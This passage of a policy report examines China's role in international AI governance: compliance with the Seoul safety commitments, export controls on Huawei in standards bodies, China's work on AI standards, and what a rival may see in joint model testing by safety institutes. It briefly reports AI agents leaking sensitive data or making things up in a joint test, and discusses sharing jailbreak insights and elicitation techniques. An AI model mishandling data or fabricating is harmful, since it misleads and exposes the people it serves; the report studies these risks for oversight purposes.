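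Twelve of the seventeen signatories from outside China kept the most easily checked part of their promise, at least eventually, but none of the three Chinese signatories did. Three companies are too few to show that Chinese signatories are generally less reliable, especially since one American and one French company also missed the deadline. But signing alone did not give outsiders any new information about Chinese developers' safety practices.

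Publishing a safety framework doesn't prove much either, and an organizer who asks only for a framework may get a weak one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve that existed and found commitments so vague that readers often couldn't tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%.

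Large Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, made similar promises at home in December 2024, when they signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), they promised to set up safety and risk management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support safety research.

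Carnegie Endowment (2025) found distinctive similarities between the Chinese commitments and the Seoul text. Both include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find severe threats, and openness about what models can and can't do. AGORA's summary of those commitments does not include two of the most demanding parts of the Seoul text, the thresholds for intolerable risk and the promise to hold back a model that exceeds them.

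| | Seoul commitments | AI Industry Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | December 2024 |
| Chinese signatories | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others |
| Model testing | Internal and external red-teaming | Rigorous testing, including red-teaming |
| Publication | A safety framework before the Paris summit | More transparency about models |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Yes, in the extreme | Not in AGORA's summary |

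The resemblance suggests that ideas from Seoul reached companies that never signed there, though both texts may reflect practices that developers already knew. The Carnegie Endowment hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments in Paris and lay the groundwork for common practices worldwide. MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the Paris summit, but the larger companies signed only the domestic version. A company that signs at home can satisfy its own regulators without answering to a foreign host, and foreign governments play no part in checking what it does.

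### What happened to Zhipu

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. In January 2025, a few weeks before Zhipu's safety framework was due, the US Commerce Department placed the company on the Entity List. The department said it did so because Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernize China's military.

These events don't conflict legally. Britain and South Korea announced the commitments, and the text includes duties for companies but no benefits in return. American officials put an organization on the Entity List if they judge its activities to be contrary to national security or foreign policy. A company can test its models carefully and still be listed because of who its customers are.

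The listing may have made Zhipu less willing to publish its framework, since it showed that a foreign government could penalize the company whatever it signed. But MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments weeks after the listing and did not publish one either, so other causes are at least as likely. The listing also did not deter every Chinese developer from joining, since these two did.

A company in Zhipu's position can expect some publicity from signing, and perhaps contact with foreign experts. It shouldn't expect protection from export controls, and what it publishes about its models' capabilities might help officials who are considering a restriction. A company that wants protection has to seek it from the government that issues the controls before signing.

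Governments would have good reason not to protect signatories from export controls. Such protection would be most valuable to the companies that American officials trust least, and those companies would sign whether or not they meant to comply. Signing would then be even weaker evidence of a company's intentions than it is now. A host could more sensibly offer signatories something it controls, such as help with testing or a place in a technical project, and make clear that other governments remain free to act.

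Zhipu also kept developing advanced models after the listing, and its GLM 5.3 was among China's best in late 2026. A company can thus become more important to a safety agreement after the United States puts it on the Entity List.

Industry groups offer another route for contact, but all six members of the best-known one, the Frontier Model Forum, are American. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its founding criteria required members to develop frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, but did not restrict nationality. A Chinese developer without a published safety framework would find it hard to demonstrate that commitment, and American members would have to consider export controls before sharing technical details with it.

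### Experts on the International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to a role for Chinese experts that doesn't depend on their government signing each new declaration. The participating countries agreed to support a report on the state of the science, now the International AI Safety Report, and Sunak announced that they had all committed to nominate experts. He compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarizes climate science.

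The comparison with the IPCC is only partly accurate, because governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, whereas a group of academics led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, writes the AI report. An advisory panel with representatives of the participating countries comments on the group's work, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A Chinese representative can therefore read drafts and object to them but cannot block the report.

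A seat on the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report was probably China's most useful gain from the invitation. It gave Chinese experts regular contact with foreign ones on a subject where a leak does little harm, because the finished report is public. China kept the seat after refusing to sign in Seoul. It was among roughly thirty countries and international organizations that backed the 2026 edition, published shortly before the New Delhi summit, while the United States declined to support it. China's presence was not an obvious cause of the American refusal, since the United States had supported the previous edition with China on the panel.

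However, an agreed account of the risks does not commit either country to act on them. It may reduce arguments over whether a danger is real, but a government can accept the science and still believe that its rival will race.

### Choosing the agenda, the sessions and the text

A broad agenda makes it easier for a rival to find something it wants, but it leaves less time for safety. China's interest in developing countries fits better at a summit about access to AI than at one about catastrophic risk. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that South Korea had diluted the summit series by adding innovation and inclusivity, and French officials planned to make safety one of five topics. TIME compared the Paris and New Delhi summits to trade fairs. China signed at Bletchley, where the agenda was almost entirely safety, so a host doesn't have to broaden the agenda to get a Chinese signature.

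Closed sessions let allies discuss tests and security without revealing their methods to a rival, but they cause problems when the host hides them. Britain could have announced beforehand that the testing session was for governments whose developers had agreed to give access to unreleased models, and invited any other government to meet the same condition. China would probably have declined, but it would have known the condition for attending. Instead, Britain kept China's vice-minister off the list and out of the photograph, which caused offence and didn't protect any information.

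A group invited to a closed session can also continue long after it. The group that met at Bletchley to discuss testing became the core of the Network, though nobody had chosen its members with a permanent organization in mind. Published entry conditions and a review date would help here too.

The host has to choose between a detailed summit text and one that more governments will sign. Both rivals can sign a general declaration that changes nothing, as in New Delhi, while the invited rival may not sign a specific one, as in Seoul. A host can instead publish both a short declaration for everyone and a detailed agreement for governments willing to do more. This works badly if the host celebrates the number of signatures on the declaration and neglects the agreement, or if the rival cannot comment on the agreement before the others finish it, because the rival then has little reason to join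 later.

The Seoul commitments gave companies a task and a deadline, so anyone can now count which ones delivered. The next host could have read out the names of the companies that missed the deadline and asked them for a new date. The list would have included companies from several countries, so the request would not have singled out China.

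## Admitting a rival's companies to standards bodies

A seat on a standards body can give a rival's companies more influence than an invitation to a summit. Companies that sign a summit commitment usually accept a text that others wrote, but in a standards body their engineers help write the standards, often over several years and alongside competitors. Their participation also raises export control issues, because the controls can cover what engineers tell one another.

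### How a committee makes a standard

Standards for information technology let separate components work together, as Wi-Fi and mobile networks do, explain Baron and Kanevskaia, in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*. The main committee for AI standards, SC 42, broadly follows the general procedure of its two parent organizations, ISO and IEC:

1. A member country's standards body proposes a project. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the members voting approve and at least four or five, depending on the committee's size, promise experts.
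2. A working group writes the drafts under a convenor, who runs its meetings. The experts mostly work for companies, universities or institutes.
3. The committee sends a draft to the member countries, and the working group answers their comments.
4. The countries vote on the full draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
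5. After corrections, and sometimes another ballot, ISO and IEC publish the standard.

Each country has one vote, however many experts it sends. If 30 countries vote on a full draft, blocking it takes eight votes against, so China would need seven allies. Standards bodies use "consensus" more loosely than bodies where any member has a veto. The US government's definition, which DLA Piper (2020) summarizes, requires general agreement but not unanimity.

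Other standards bodies take companies as members directly. They include the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the standards behind web pages, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose committees wrote the Wi-Fi standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the IEEE is not truly international because so many of its participants are American, and that ISO and IEC, whose members are national bodies, are more promising.

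### What a seat is worth to a company

A company can earn money from a standard if it owns a patent that every compliant product must use. The company normally promises to license the patent on reasonable terms, but it still collects fees. For example, a hypothetical fee of 50 cents on each of 200 million devices sold in a year would bring in $100 million.

Delegates also see drafts long before the public does, so their companies can start designing products early. If a draft matches what a company already makes, its competitors have to redesign their products. For AI, the advantage may come from how models are tested, since a company would like the official accuracy test to be one that its own models pass easily.

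Companies with products at stake tend to send the most people. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) found that 20 of 397 organizations supplied half the representatives in the W3C's chartered groups, which write the formal standards. Apart from experts the W3C invited individually, the four largest contingents came from major browser makers. American organizations dominated. A few well-funded companies can therefore have great influence in a body that is open to all, whether or not a rival state has joined.

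### When speaking in a meeting might be an export

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to share most technology covered by US export rules with Huawei, even in conversation. Huawei took part in more than 400 standards organizations, according to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove. Each organization had to decide whether Huawei could stay, and American members had to decide whether they could still join technical discussions with it.

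The department's early guidance made matters worse. On 22 May it issued a temporary licence that allowed American companies to work with Huawei on 5G mobile standards where necessary. In August it added 46 more affiliates to the list and removed the 5G provision from the licence, saying that existing rules were sufficient. It also published an advisory opinion that required a licence for many kinds of standards work with Huawei. *Standards Bodies Are Under Friendly Fire in the War on Huawei* (Schwartz 2020) explains that these included sharing information in nonpublic working groups and technical committees. Committees do most of their drafting in such groups.

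Organizations interpreted the rules differently. A group of industry consortia told the department that some of them had suspended Huawei while others had limited it to non-technical activities, according to RCR Wireless' *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (2019). RCR Wireless also reported that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO, held that open standards work could continue as before.

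Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, described three responses by standards organizations. Some expelled Huawei, which gave it a reason to support competing standards elsewhere. Some made every meeting public, which discouraged companies from revealing their plans. Many seemed to keep Huawei as a member and bar American companies from work in which Huawei was directly involved. Under this arrangement, the Americans had to stop contributing when Huawei joined a call.

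Open-source software projects had less trouble than standards organizations. *Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei* predicted a significant effect on most standards organizations and a negligible one on most open-source projects, mainly because of differences in transparency.

In late May 2019, the IEEE extended the restrictions to scientific publishing by telling its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and the IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The episode shows how a cautious organization can exclude people whom the law allows it to keep, although it concerned peer review and not the IEEE's standards committees.

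### What the exemptions of 2020, 2022 and 2024 allowed

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, corrected the problem in three steps. Its *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) exempted only Huawei, and later rules widened the exemption.

| Rule | Which restricted organizations | What American companies could share | For what purpose |
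|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Low-level technology | Writing or revising a standard in a recognized standards organization |
| September 2022 | Organizations listed under the main Entity List provision | Low-level technology and software, and specified cryptography | Developing, adopting or applying a voluntary standard, with the intention of publishing it |
| July 2024 | All those covered by the export rules' part on restricted users and uses | The same as in 2022 | The same, plus work on standards already published and on compulsory ones |

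"Low-level" here covers two legal categories. The first, EAR99, contains items that are subject to the export rules but are not on the Commerce Control List, the department's catalogue of sensitive goods and technology. The second contains items on that list that the department controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

The department received 22 relevant comments about its 2020 rule on Huawei. All were generally supportive, but most said companies were still unsure what they could do when other listed organizations took part, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List* (2022). The 2022 rule therefore defined which activities were permitted rather than which organizations. It still required a licence for one-on-one conversations unrelated to standards work, and for work on a standard that nobody intended to publish.

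The exemption still did not cover the provisions under which the department had added more than 400 organizations since June 2020, so delegates had to keep checking who was present and under which provision each organization was restricted. Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) reports that one commenter expected its legal department to forbid attendance at any meeting that listed organizations might join.

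The 2024 rule closed most of the gap by removing technology from the export rules when a company releases it for qualifying standards work. The earlier rules had waived the licence requirement but left the technology under the export rules. The standard must be published, or the participants must intend to publish it. ISO sells most of its standards, but a fee doesn't disqualify a standard as long as any interested person can buy it.

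This covers discussion with a company such as Zhipu, which the department listed in 2025, if the discussion meets the other conditions. It does not cover more tightly controlled technology, such as sensitive details of an advanced chip's design, even if sharing it would help the committee.

### How the restriction weakened American influence

The rule restricted people who held American technology, so American engineers had to consult a lawyer before answering Huawei's proposals. Huawei's engineers could still submit proposals wherever the standards organization let them.

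Suppose, for example, that 20 companies contribute actively to a committee, of which eight are American, three are Chinese and nine are from elsewhere. If half of the American companies stop contributing, the American share of active companies drops from 40% to 25%. The Chinese share rises from 15% to about 19%, even though the Chinese companies are doing nothing new. Companies from other countries gain the most, rising from 45% to about 56%.

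Research supports this account. Chen (2023), in *The Ripple Effects of Technology Outflow Restrictions on an International Ecosystem*, studied how the sanctions on Huawei affected an organization that sets international standards. She found that the sanctions reduced American companies' influence relative to Huawei's. She also found that companies responded to the political risk by cooperating more with others from their own country, which she calls huddling. Domestic partners are safer, and a group of them has more political weight with governments at home and abroad.

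Chen's *Who steps into the void?* tracks the proposals of 67 non-American companies other than Huawei through 535 meetings of 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards. Companies gained influence after the sanctions if their technology could replace that of Huawei or the Americans, or if they could carry information between the two sides. Replacements gained more if the other participants already knew them well.

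This is the best evidence in this report on how influence changed, but it covers only one industry, and Huawei faced other restrictions during the same years. A fall in relative influence also doesn't show how much worse the resulting standards were for American companies.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, American companies stopped sharing information because listed organizations were taking part, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One commenter also warned that excluded organizations might not disclose security flaws they found. That commenter wanted looser controls, so the warning deserves some caution. But the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, still concluded that losing American participation was a greater security threat than sharing low-level technology.

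Mobile standards did not split. Rethink Research's *Ericsson CEO fears west will lose out in a geopolitical standards split* (2021) reports that American and Chinese engineers were still attending meetings together in 2021, although the risk of two incompatible systems remained. An American telecoms association warned the same year that the global system might fragment if US export controls remained, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Controls Contributing to Proliferation of Chinese Tech Standards, Industry Says* (2021).

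Before a restriction on a rival state's company takes effect, the government imposing it should decide what its own companies may say in committees they share with that company. In the Huawei case, the government took five years to give an answer that applied broadly.

### China's place in the AI committee

Chinese experts already have a substantial role in SC 42, for which ANSI provides the secretariat. More than 100 are registered across its five working groups, six joint working groups and two ad hoc groups, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European-funded office that follows standards work in China. They convene two of the five working groups, on data and on computational approaches to AI, and provide the secretary for the second.

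SESEC credits them with leading six published international standards and five more in development. Judging by their titles, only two of the published six are full international standards. Two are technical specifications, which committees use for subjects that aren't yet settled, and two are technical reports, which inform readers without setting requirements. The subjects include data quality, the controllability of automated systems, and how to measure the performance of a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories). Of the five in development, three are full standards and two are technical specifications.

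China also has a national committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, that mirrors the international one. The China Electronics Standardization Institute runs its secretariat. Its second Standards Week, in December 2025, drew more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The number of AI standards in China's national plan had grown from 280 in July to 344, including 136 national standards and 208 for particular sectors.

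For 2026 the national committee planned to develop tests for large models and computing power, set up working groups with industries such as carmaking and petrochemicals, and build a test bed to check whether Chinese AI software and chips work together. It also aimed to lead international work on standards for the risks of generative AI, machine learning, and adding outside knowledge to trained models. It wanted closer ties with ANSI and European standards bodies, so its plan covered both membership of international bodies and domestic development.

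China leads the SC 42 project on managing the risks of generative AI. Experts from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud who contribute to that project also drafted a proposal for a Chinese standard on the subject. They borrowed the international draft's framework but expected to change the specifications too much for the Chinese standard to count as an adoption of the international one. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard before the international one.

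China's membership in standards bodies has thus spread a common framework but not common requirements. The framework still helps somewhat, because foreign testers can follow a risk assessment more easily when it uses familiar categories. But a foreign company can't assume that a product that meets the international standard will also meet China's requirements.

Foreign companies can join some of China's standards work, though few do. Siemens was the only foreign company involved in the first two parts of China's new standards for large models. A government negotiating over seats on standards bodies could ask for more access to the Chinese work in return.

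### Standards for AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, websites or other agents. They need protocols, which are shared rules for finding one another, proving who they are and exchanging instructions. If Chinese and American agents use different protocols, a company that sells to both markets has to build for both protocols.

By December 2025 China's national committee was preparing nine technical guidance documents on AI agents. Seven form a series on connecting agents, with parts on identity, discovery, interaction and tool use. After a pilot phase, the documents may become voluntary or even compulsory national standards, according to SESEC.

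The American companies Anthropic and Google created two of the main protocols outside China. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent connects agents to each other. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, now hosts both. The Chinese companies Huawei and Tencent have long been members of the foundation, but membership doesn't by itself give a company a vote on either protocol.

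A formal seat matters less for these protocols than it did for 5G because anyone can read the specifications and build on them, and developers can propose changes in public. A Chinese phone maker could support both these protocols and the Chinese series. Supporting both becomes less attractive if regulators make the Chinese series compulsory and the two sets of identity rules conflict.

### Do Chinese companies capture standards?

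Critics of Chinese participation usually point to the number of leadership posts and proposals. *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that neither is a good measure of power. A committee chair can shape the agenda, the order of speakers and the running of meetings, but other members still have to accept the text. ITIF (2021) had earlier looked at patents, proposals and leadership posts in two telecoms bodies and saw no reason to panic in those measures, though it thought American officials had good reason to be wary.

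The Carnegie Endowment read the comments that 15 American organizations, mostly industry associations, sent to a government study in 2021. Most didn't believe that China was breaking or manipulating the rules of standards bodies, but they thought its mobilization of companies threatened their competitiveness. They wanted Washington to make it easier for American companies to take part in the bodies instead of trying to reform them.

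Acceptance rates would be a better test than counts of proposals:

acceptance rate = proposals adopted / proposals submitted

Suppose one company submits 1,000 proposals and the committee adopts 200, while another submits 300 and has 120 adopted. The first has more text in the standard, but its adoption rate is 20%, compared with 40% for the second. If the first company's government rewards every submission, many of the 1,000 may be proposals that nobody expected to pass. The adoption rate is also an imperfect measure of influence, because it counts a proposal that corrects a comma the same as one that determines who owns the essential patents.

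The Chinese record in SC 42 can't settle the matter, because a list of six published documents and five projects leaves out any proposals that failed. Some prominent Chinese proposals have failed in other bodies. In 2019, Huawei and Chinese partners proposed New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Western governments and internet engineers opposed it, and the ITU did not adopt it.

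This evidence doesn't support the claim that Chinese companies control the standards bodies they join. They may still strongly influence particular subjects, especially where they supply the convenor and the first draft and few other companies send anyone. The best defence is for other companies to send competent engineers, which the Huawei restrictions made harder.

### WAPI and the cost of a separate standard

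China has tried before to set its own standard for a technology the rest of the world shared. In 2003, when Wi-Fi's original encryption was known to be weak, it announced WAPI, a security system for wireless networks. It planned to make WAPI compulsory for wireless equipment sold in China. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with selected Chinese companies, some of them potential competitors, to get the encryption technology. The United States objected, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

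China then proposed WAPI to ISO and IEC as an international standard. As a member, China could argue for WAPI and vote on it, but in 2006 the members rejected it and approved the IEEE's improvement to Wi-Fi security instead. Chinese officials complained that the process had been unfair.

WAPI still survived in China, where regulators later expected phones with Wi-Fi to support it as well. The first iPhone officially sold in China, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi, and Apple added both Wi-Fi and WAPI the following year. Manufacturers paid for extra engineering and testing, but Chinese phones could still connect to ordinary networks abroad.

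China can therefore hold a seat on a standards body and still set its own standard, which wouldn't necessarily split the market. That depends on whether products can support both standards and whether regulators insist on the national one. China could also promote its AI standards in other countries through WAICO, though SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead its members to adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

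### Preparing a delegation

A delegation needs its answers before the meeting, since an engineer can't call a lawyer in the middle of a discussion. For American companies, the 2024 rule gives this starting point, which their lawyers should check against any later changes:

| Material | Position under the 2024 rule | Who should clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards and papers | Generally outside export controls | The delegate |
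| Low-level technology or software for a standard the committee will publish | Exempt | The company's export-control officer, before the project starts |
| Cryptography for the same purpose | Exempt only in the categories the rule names | An export-control lawyer |
| More tightly controlled technology | No standards exemption; may need a licence | A lawyer, then the Commerce Department if necessary |
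| Private talk about other business | No standards exemption | The export-control officer, as for any foreign contact |
| Unpatched security flaws or secret test questions | The exemption may apply, but sharing may still be unwise | The security team and the head of delegation |

Delegates from other countries have to check their own countries' laws and check whether they are carrying any American technology. Everyone should know who can approve an unexpected request during the meeting, and should be free to answer "I'll reply in writing".

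The head of delegation should also keep a simple record of who attends, who submits text and whose text the committee adopts. Without figures from before a new restriction, nobody can tell afterwards whether it emptied the seats. Signs that a committee is splitting include:

- Delegates still attend but stop submitting text or answering technical questions.
- Companies settle their positions in national groups and no longer change them in the meeting.
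- Members avoid meeting in one country because of visas or export controls.
- A national committee publishes its own version while the international draft is still open, with requirements that conflict with it.
- A regulator makes the national version compulsory and refuses to accept tests based on the international one.

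## Deciding what a rival may see in a testing body

A standards committee intends to publish what it writes, so a rival with a seat mostly gets to read and shape the text early. AI safety institutes also handle material they never intend to publish, such as secret test questions and techniques for getting a model to help with a cyberattack. The risk of admitting China to the Network depends on which of this material the members share.

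### How institutes test a model together

In a joint test, several institutes give the same tasks to the same models and compare what they find. Going by the guidance and essays that UK AISI summarizes, the work has roughly these steps:

1. The institutes agree on what the test should show, for example whether an AI agent leaks customer data during ordinary office work.
2. They choose or write the tasks, and build a simulated workplace with the files and software the agent will use.
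3. They fix the settings that affect scores, such as which tools the model gets and how much text it may produce.
4. Each institute runs the tasks and logs what the model did.
5. They score the logs with fixed rules, another AI model, human reviewers or a mix of these.
6. They compare scores, look for the causes of any disagreement, and decide what to publish.

The Network's third joint exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the cybersecurity work. Agents had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them, according to Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026). They could misjudge how private the data was, misjudge who would read it, or make things up. Automated graders and human reviewers could also disagree about whether an agent had done anything wrong.

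The Singaporean and Korean institutes then ran their own test of the problem with more realistic tasks. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that both sides learned about running a test with several parties as well as about test methods. Such experience is hard to get from a report, so an outsider misses something even when the institutes publish their results.

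### What each kind of information is worth

In February 2026, the Network's members had still not settled what evaluators should share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, but it would withhold sensitive data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with insights into jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards).

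The table below builds on that distinction. Its order, from least to most dangerous, is a judgement and not a Network rule.

| Information | What a rival would gain | What the host would gain | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test principles | A shared vocabulary, most of it already public | Chinese test reports that it can interpret | Very low |
| Statistical methods | More reliable measurements of its own models | Chinese results with honest margins of error | Very low |
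| Results | Knowledge of where the host's models are strong or weak | The same about Chinese models, and warnings of shared hazards | Low for released models, high for unreleased ones |
| Test questions | A chance to train for the test and, on some subjects, hazardous content | A second check on the questions, and better tests in Chinese | Medium, or high for weapons and cyberattacks |
| Ways of drawing out dangerous abilities | More capable attack tools | A check that its own tests don't underestimate a model | High |
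| Model access | Outputs to learn from, help with attacks, or the weights themselves | Tests of unreleased Chinese models | Highest |

Statistical methods are safe to share with a rival. In the joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, for example, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. A standard calculation (the 95% Wilson interval) puts its true success rate between about 2% and 40%. Learning to report this range doesn't help a rival attack anything, and it makes the rival's reports more useful to everyone else.

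Test results are harder to put in a single category. A rival could test a released model itself, so it learns little from that model's score. But the full log of a successful attack can serve as instructions for repeating it, and a score on an unreleased model gives a rival early knowledge of what a competitor has built, which can ease or intensify competition.

CAISI keeps the questions in its software test PortBench secret, so developers can't train on them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%, according to CAISI (2026). On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. The two tests measure different skills, so the wider gap on PortBench doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. But a tester with only the public set could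 have concluded that the two models were close.

Testers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's full ability with techniques such as better prompts, extra tools and longer attempts. In a harmless case, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that its developer had supplied. A technique that raised scores similarly on a test of weapons knowledge would help the tester measure the danger more accurately, but it would be just as useful to somebody who wanted the weapon.

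Model access is dangerous partly because testers ask for models with safeguards switched off. CAISI and UK AISI tested American models without some of their safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. A Chinese tester with the same access could get help that the public can't, and could save the outputs to train Chinese models. The institutes couldn't offer this access on their own, because companies own the models.

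For now the host would gain little access in return, because it can already download most leading Chinese models. But in July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of observations from China's main AI conference (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). If China stops its developers from publishing their best models, a way of testing them will be worth much more to the Network's members.

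### What the Network has done so far

The plan for the Network dates from the Seoul summit of May 2024, where China signed none of the texts. The American government held the first meeting in San Francisco that November, with the same ten members the Network had in July 2026. The government did not invite China as a member, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions.

China's lack of a national AI safety institute at the time can't have been the whole reason for its absence, since Australia and Kenya had none either and both got invitations (Elmgren and Guest, *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*). DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists other guesses that observers made in private: the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then getting no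 invitation (*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, 2025).

The Network ran its first joint exercise around the San Francisco meeting. The second, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The results of the third, on agents, came out alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission.

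The United States' role in this work is unclear. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine of the ten members, all but the United States, as participants in the third exercise. Singapore's institute later counted nine partners besides itself, which would include the United States.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. A body that only discusses measurement should be easier to share with a rival than one that discusses dangerous models. But NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI, the American member, takes part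 to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". An American official could hardly support a seat for China while pursuing that last aim.

The February 2026 consensus document has eight points. For instance, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check logs for errors, state how uncertain a result is, and test in more than one language. The guidance for outside evaluators followed in July, and the members plan to cover AI agents next.

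China can read nearly all of this. The consensus points, guidance, joint exercise results and members' essays are public, and so is Inspect, the UK AISI software that CAISI uses for its own tests. A Chinese institute outside the Network misses early drafts, a say in what the members work on next, practice in joint testing, and conversations about what went wrong. It also has no access to secret tests, but nothing in the Network's published work suggests that every member sees those either.

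### China's counterpart and what it lacks

China presented CnAISDA as its equivalent of the AI safety institutes when it launched the association at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. DigiChina lists eight member institutions:

- Tsinghua University, which is the main contact point, and Peking University;
- the Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI);
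- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both of which belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions. They found no sign that it tested models itself, or that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain, by contrast, set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's leaders had credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

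Several of its members do test models. CAICT's Fangsheng platform checks model outputs for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality", according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. The Shanghai AI Lab runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform, and has built a benchmark that includes tests of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

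By July 2026, Graylin and colleagues saw Shanghai building much of the testing technology while institutes in Beijing worked on which risks to test for and why. But they found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Lab could demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affected whether regulators approved a model. If the lab has no such access or influence, CnAISDA can't offer what the Network would most want from China.

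CnAISDA's structure creates two more problems for the Network. The Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI develop advanced models as well as testing them, so secret test questions shared with CnAISDA would reach developers. Network members could ask for named testers who do no development work, but they would have trouble checking that the separation held. BAAI is also on the Entity List, and the 2024 exemption from American export rules covers work on standards, so a closed joint test with BAAI might need a licence if it involved controlled technology.

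Some of the Network's members have dealt with Chinese institutions one at a time. In October 2024, UK AISI met the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is not part of CnAISDA. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming. These contacts let a government choose the partner and the subject, which would be harder if CnAISDA had a standing seat.

### Did exclusion prompt CnAISDA?

China launched CnAISDA less than three months after the San Francisco meeting, but the order of events rules out the simple explanation that China did so because the Network had shut it out.

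In June 2024, Chinese experts at a BAAI conference spoke in favour of a national institute. In July, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for one so that China could join the growing network of institutes. The same month, the Communist Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. By September, Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing institute, was showing a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". That is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA later used.

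Several groups were competing to become the national institute, so Zeng's slide may have described a different plan. But the idea was well advanced before the San Francisco meeting.

A weaker version of the claim could be true. The organizers in Seoul left China out of the leaders' session in May 2024, a few weeks before the discussion at the BAAI conference, and the meeting in San Francisco may have sped up the launch. But no public evidence shows that either event changed the plans.

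Exclusion could also have delayed the creation of CnAISDA. Elmgren and Guest argued in November 2024 that doubt about whether China would be invited gave the Chinese government a reason not to create an institute, because it would be humiliating to copy a Western model and then be refused entry to a Western club. They also described a rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai over which would lead. Forming CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions avoided having to choose between them.

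Accounts of CnAISDA's purpose differ too. DigiChina presents it as China's bid for a role in international discussions. Singer and colleagues think that the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the experts who pushed for it were worried about catastrophic risks. The name allows for both safety and industry, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

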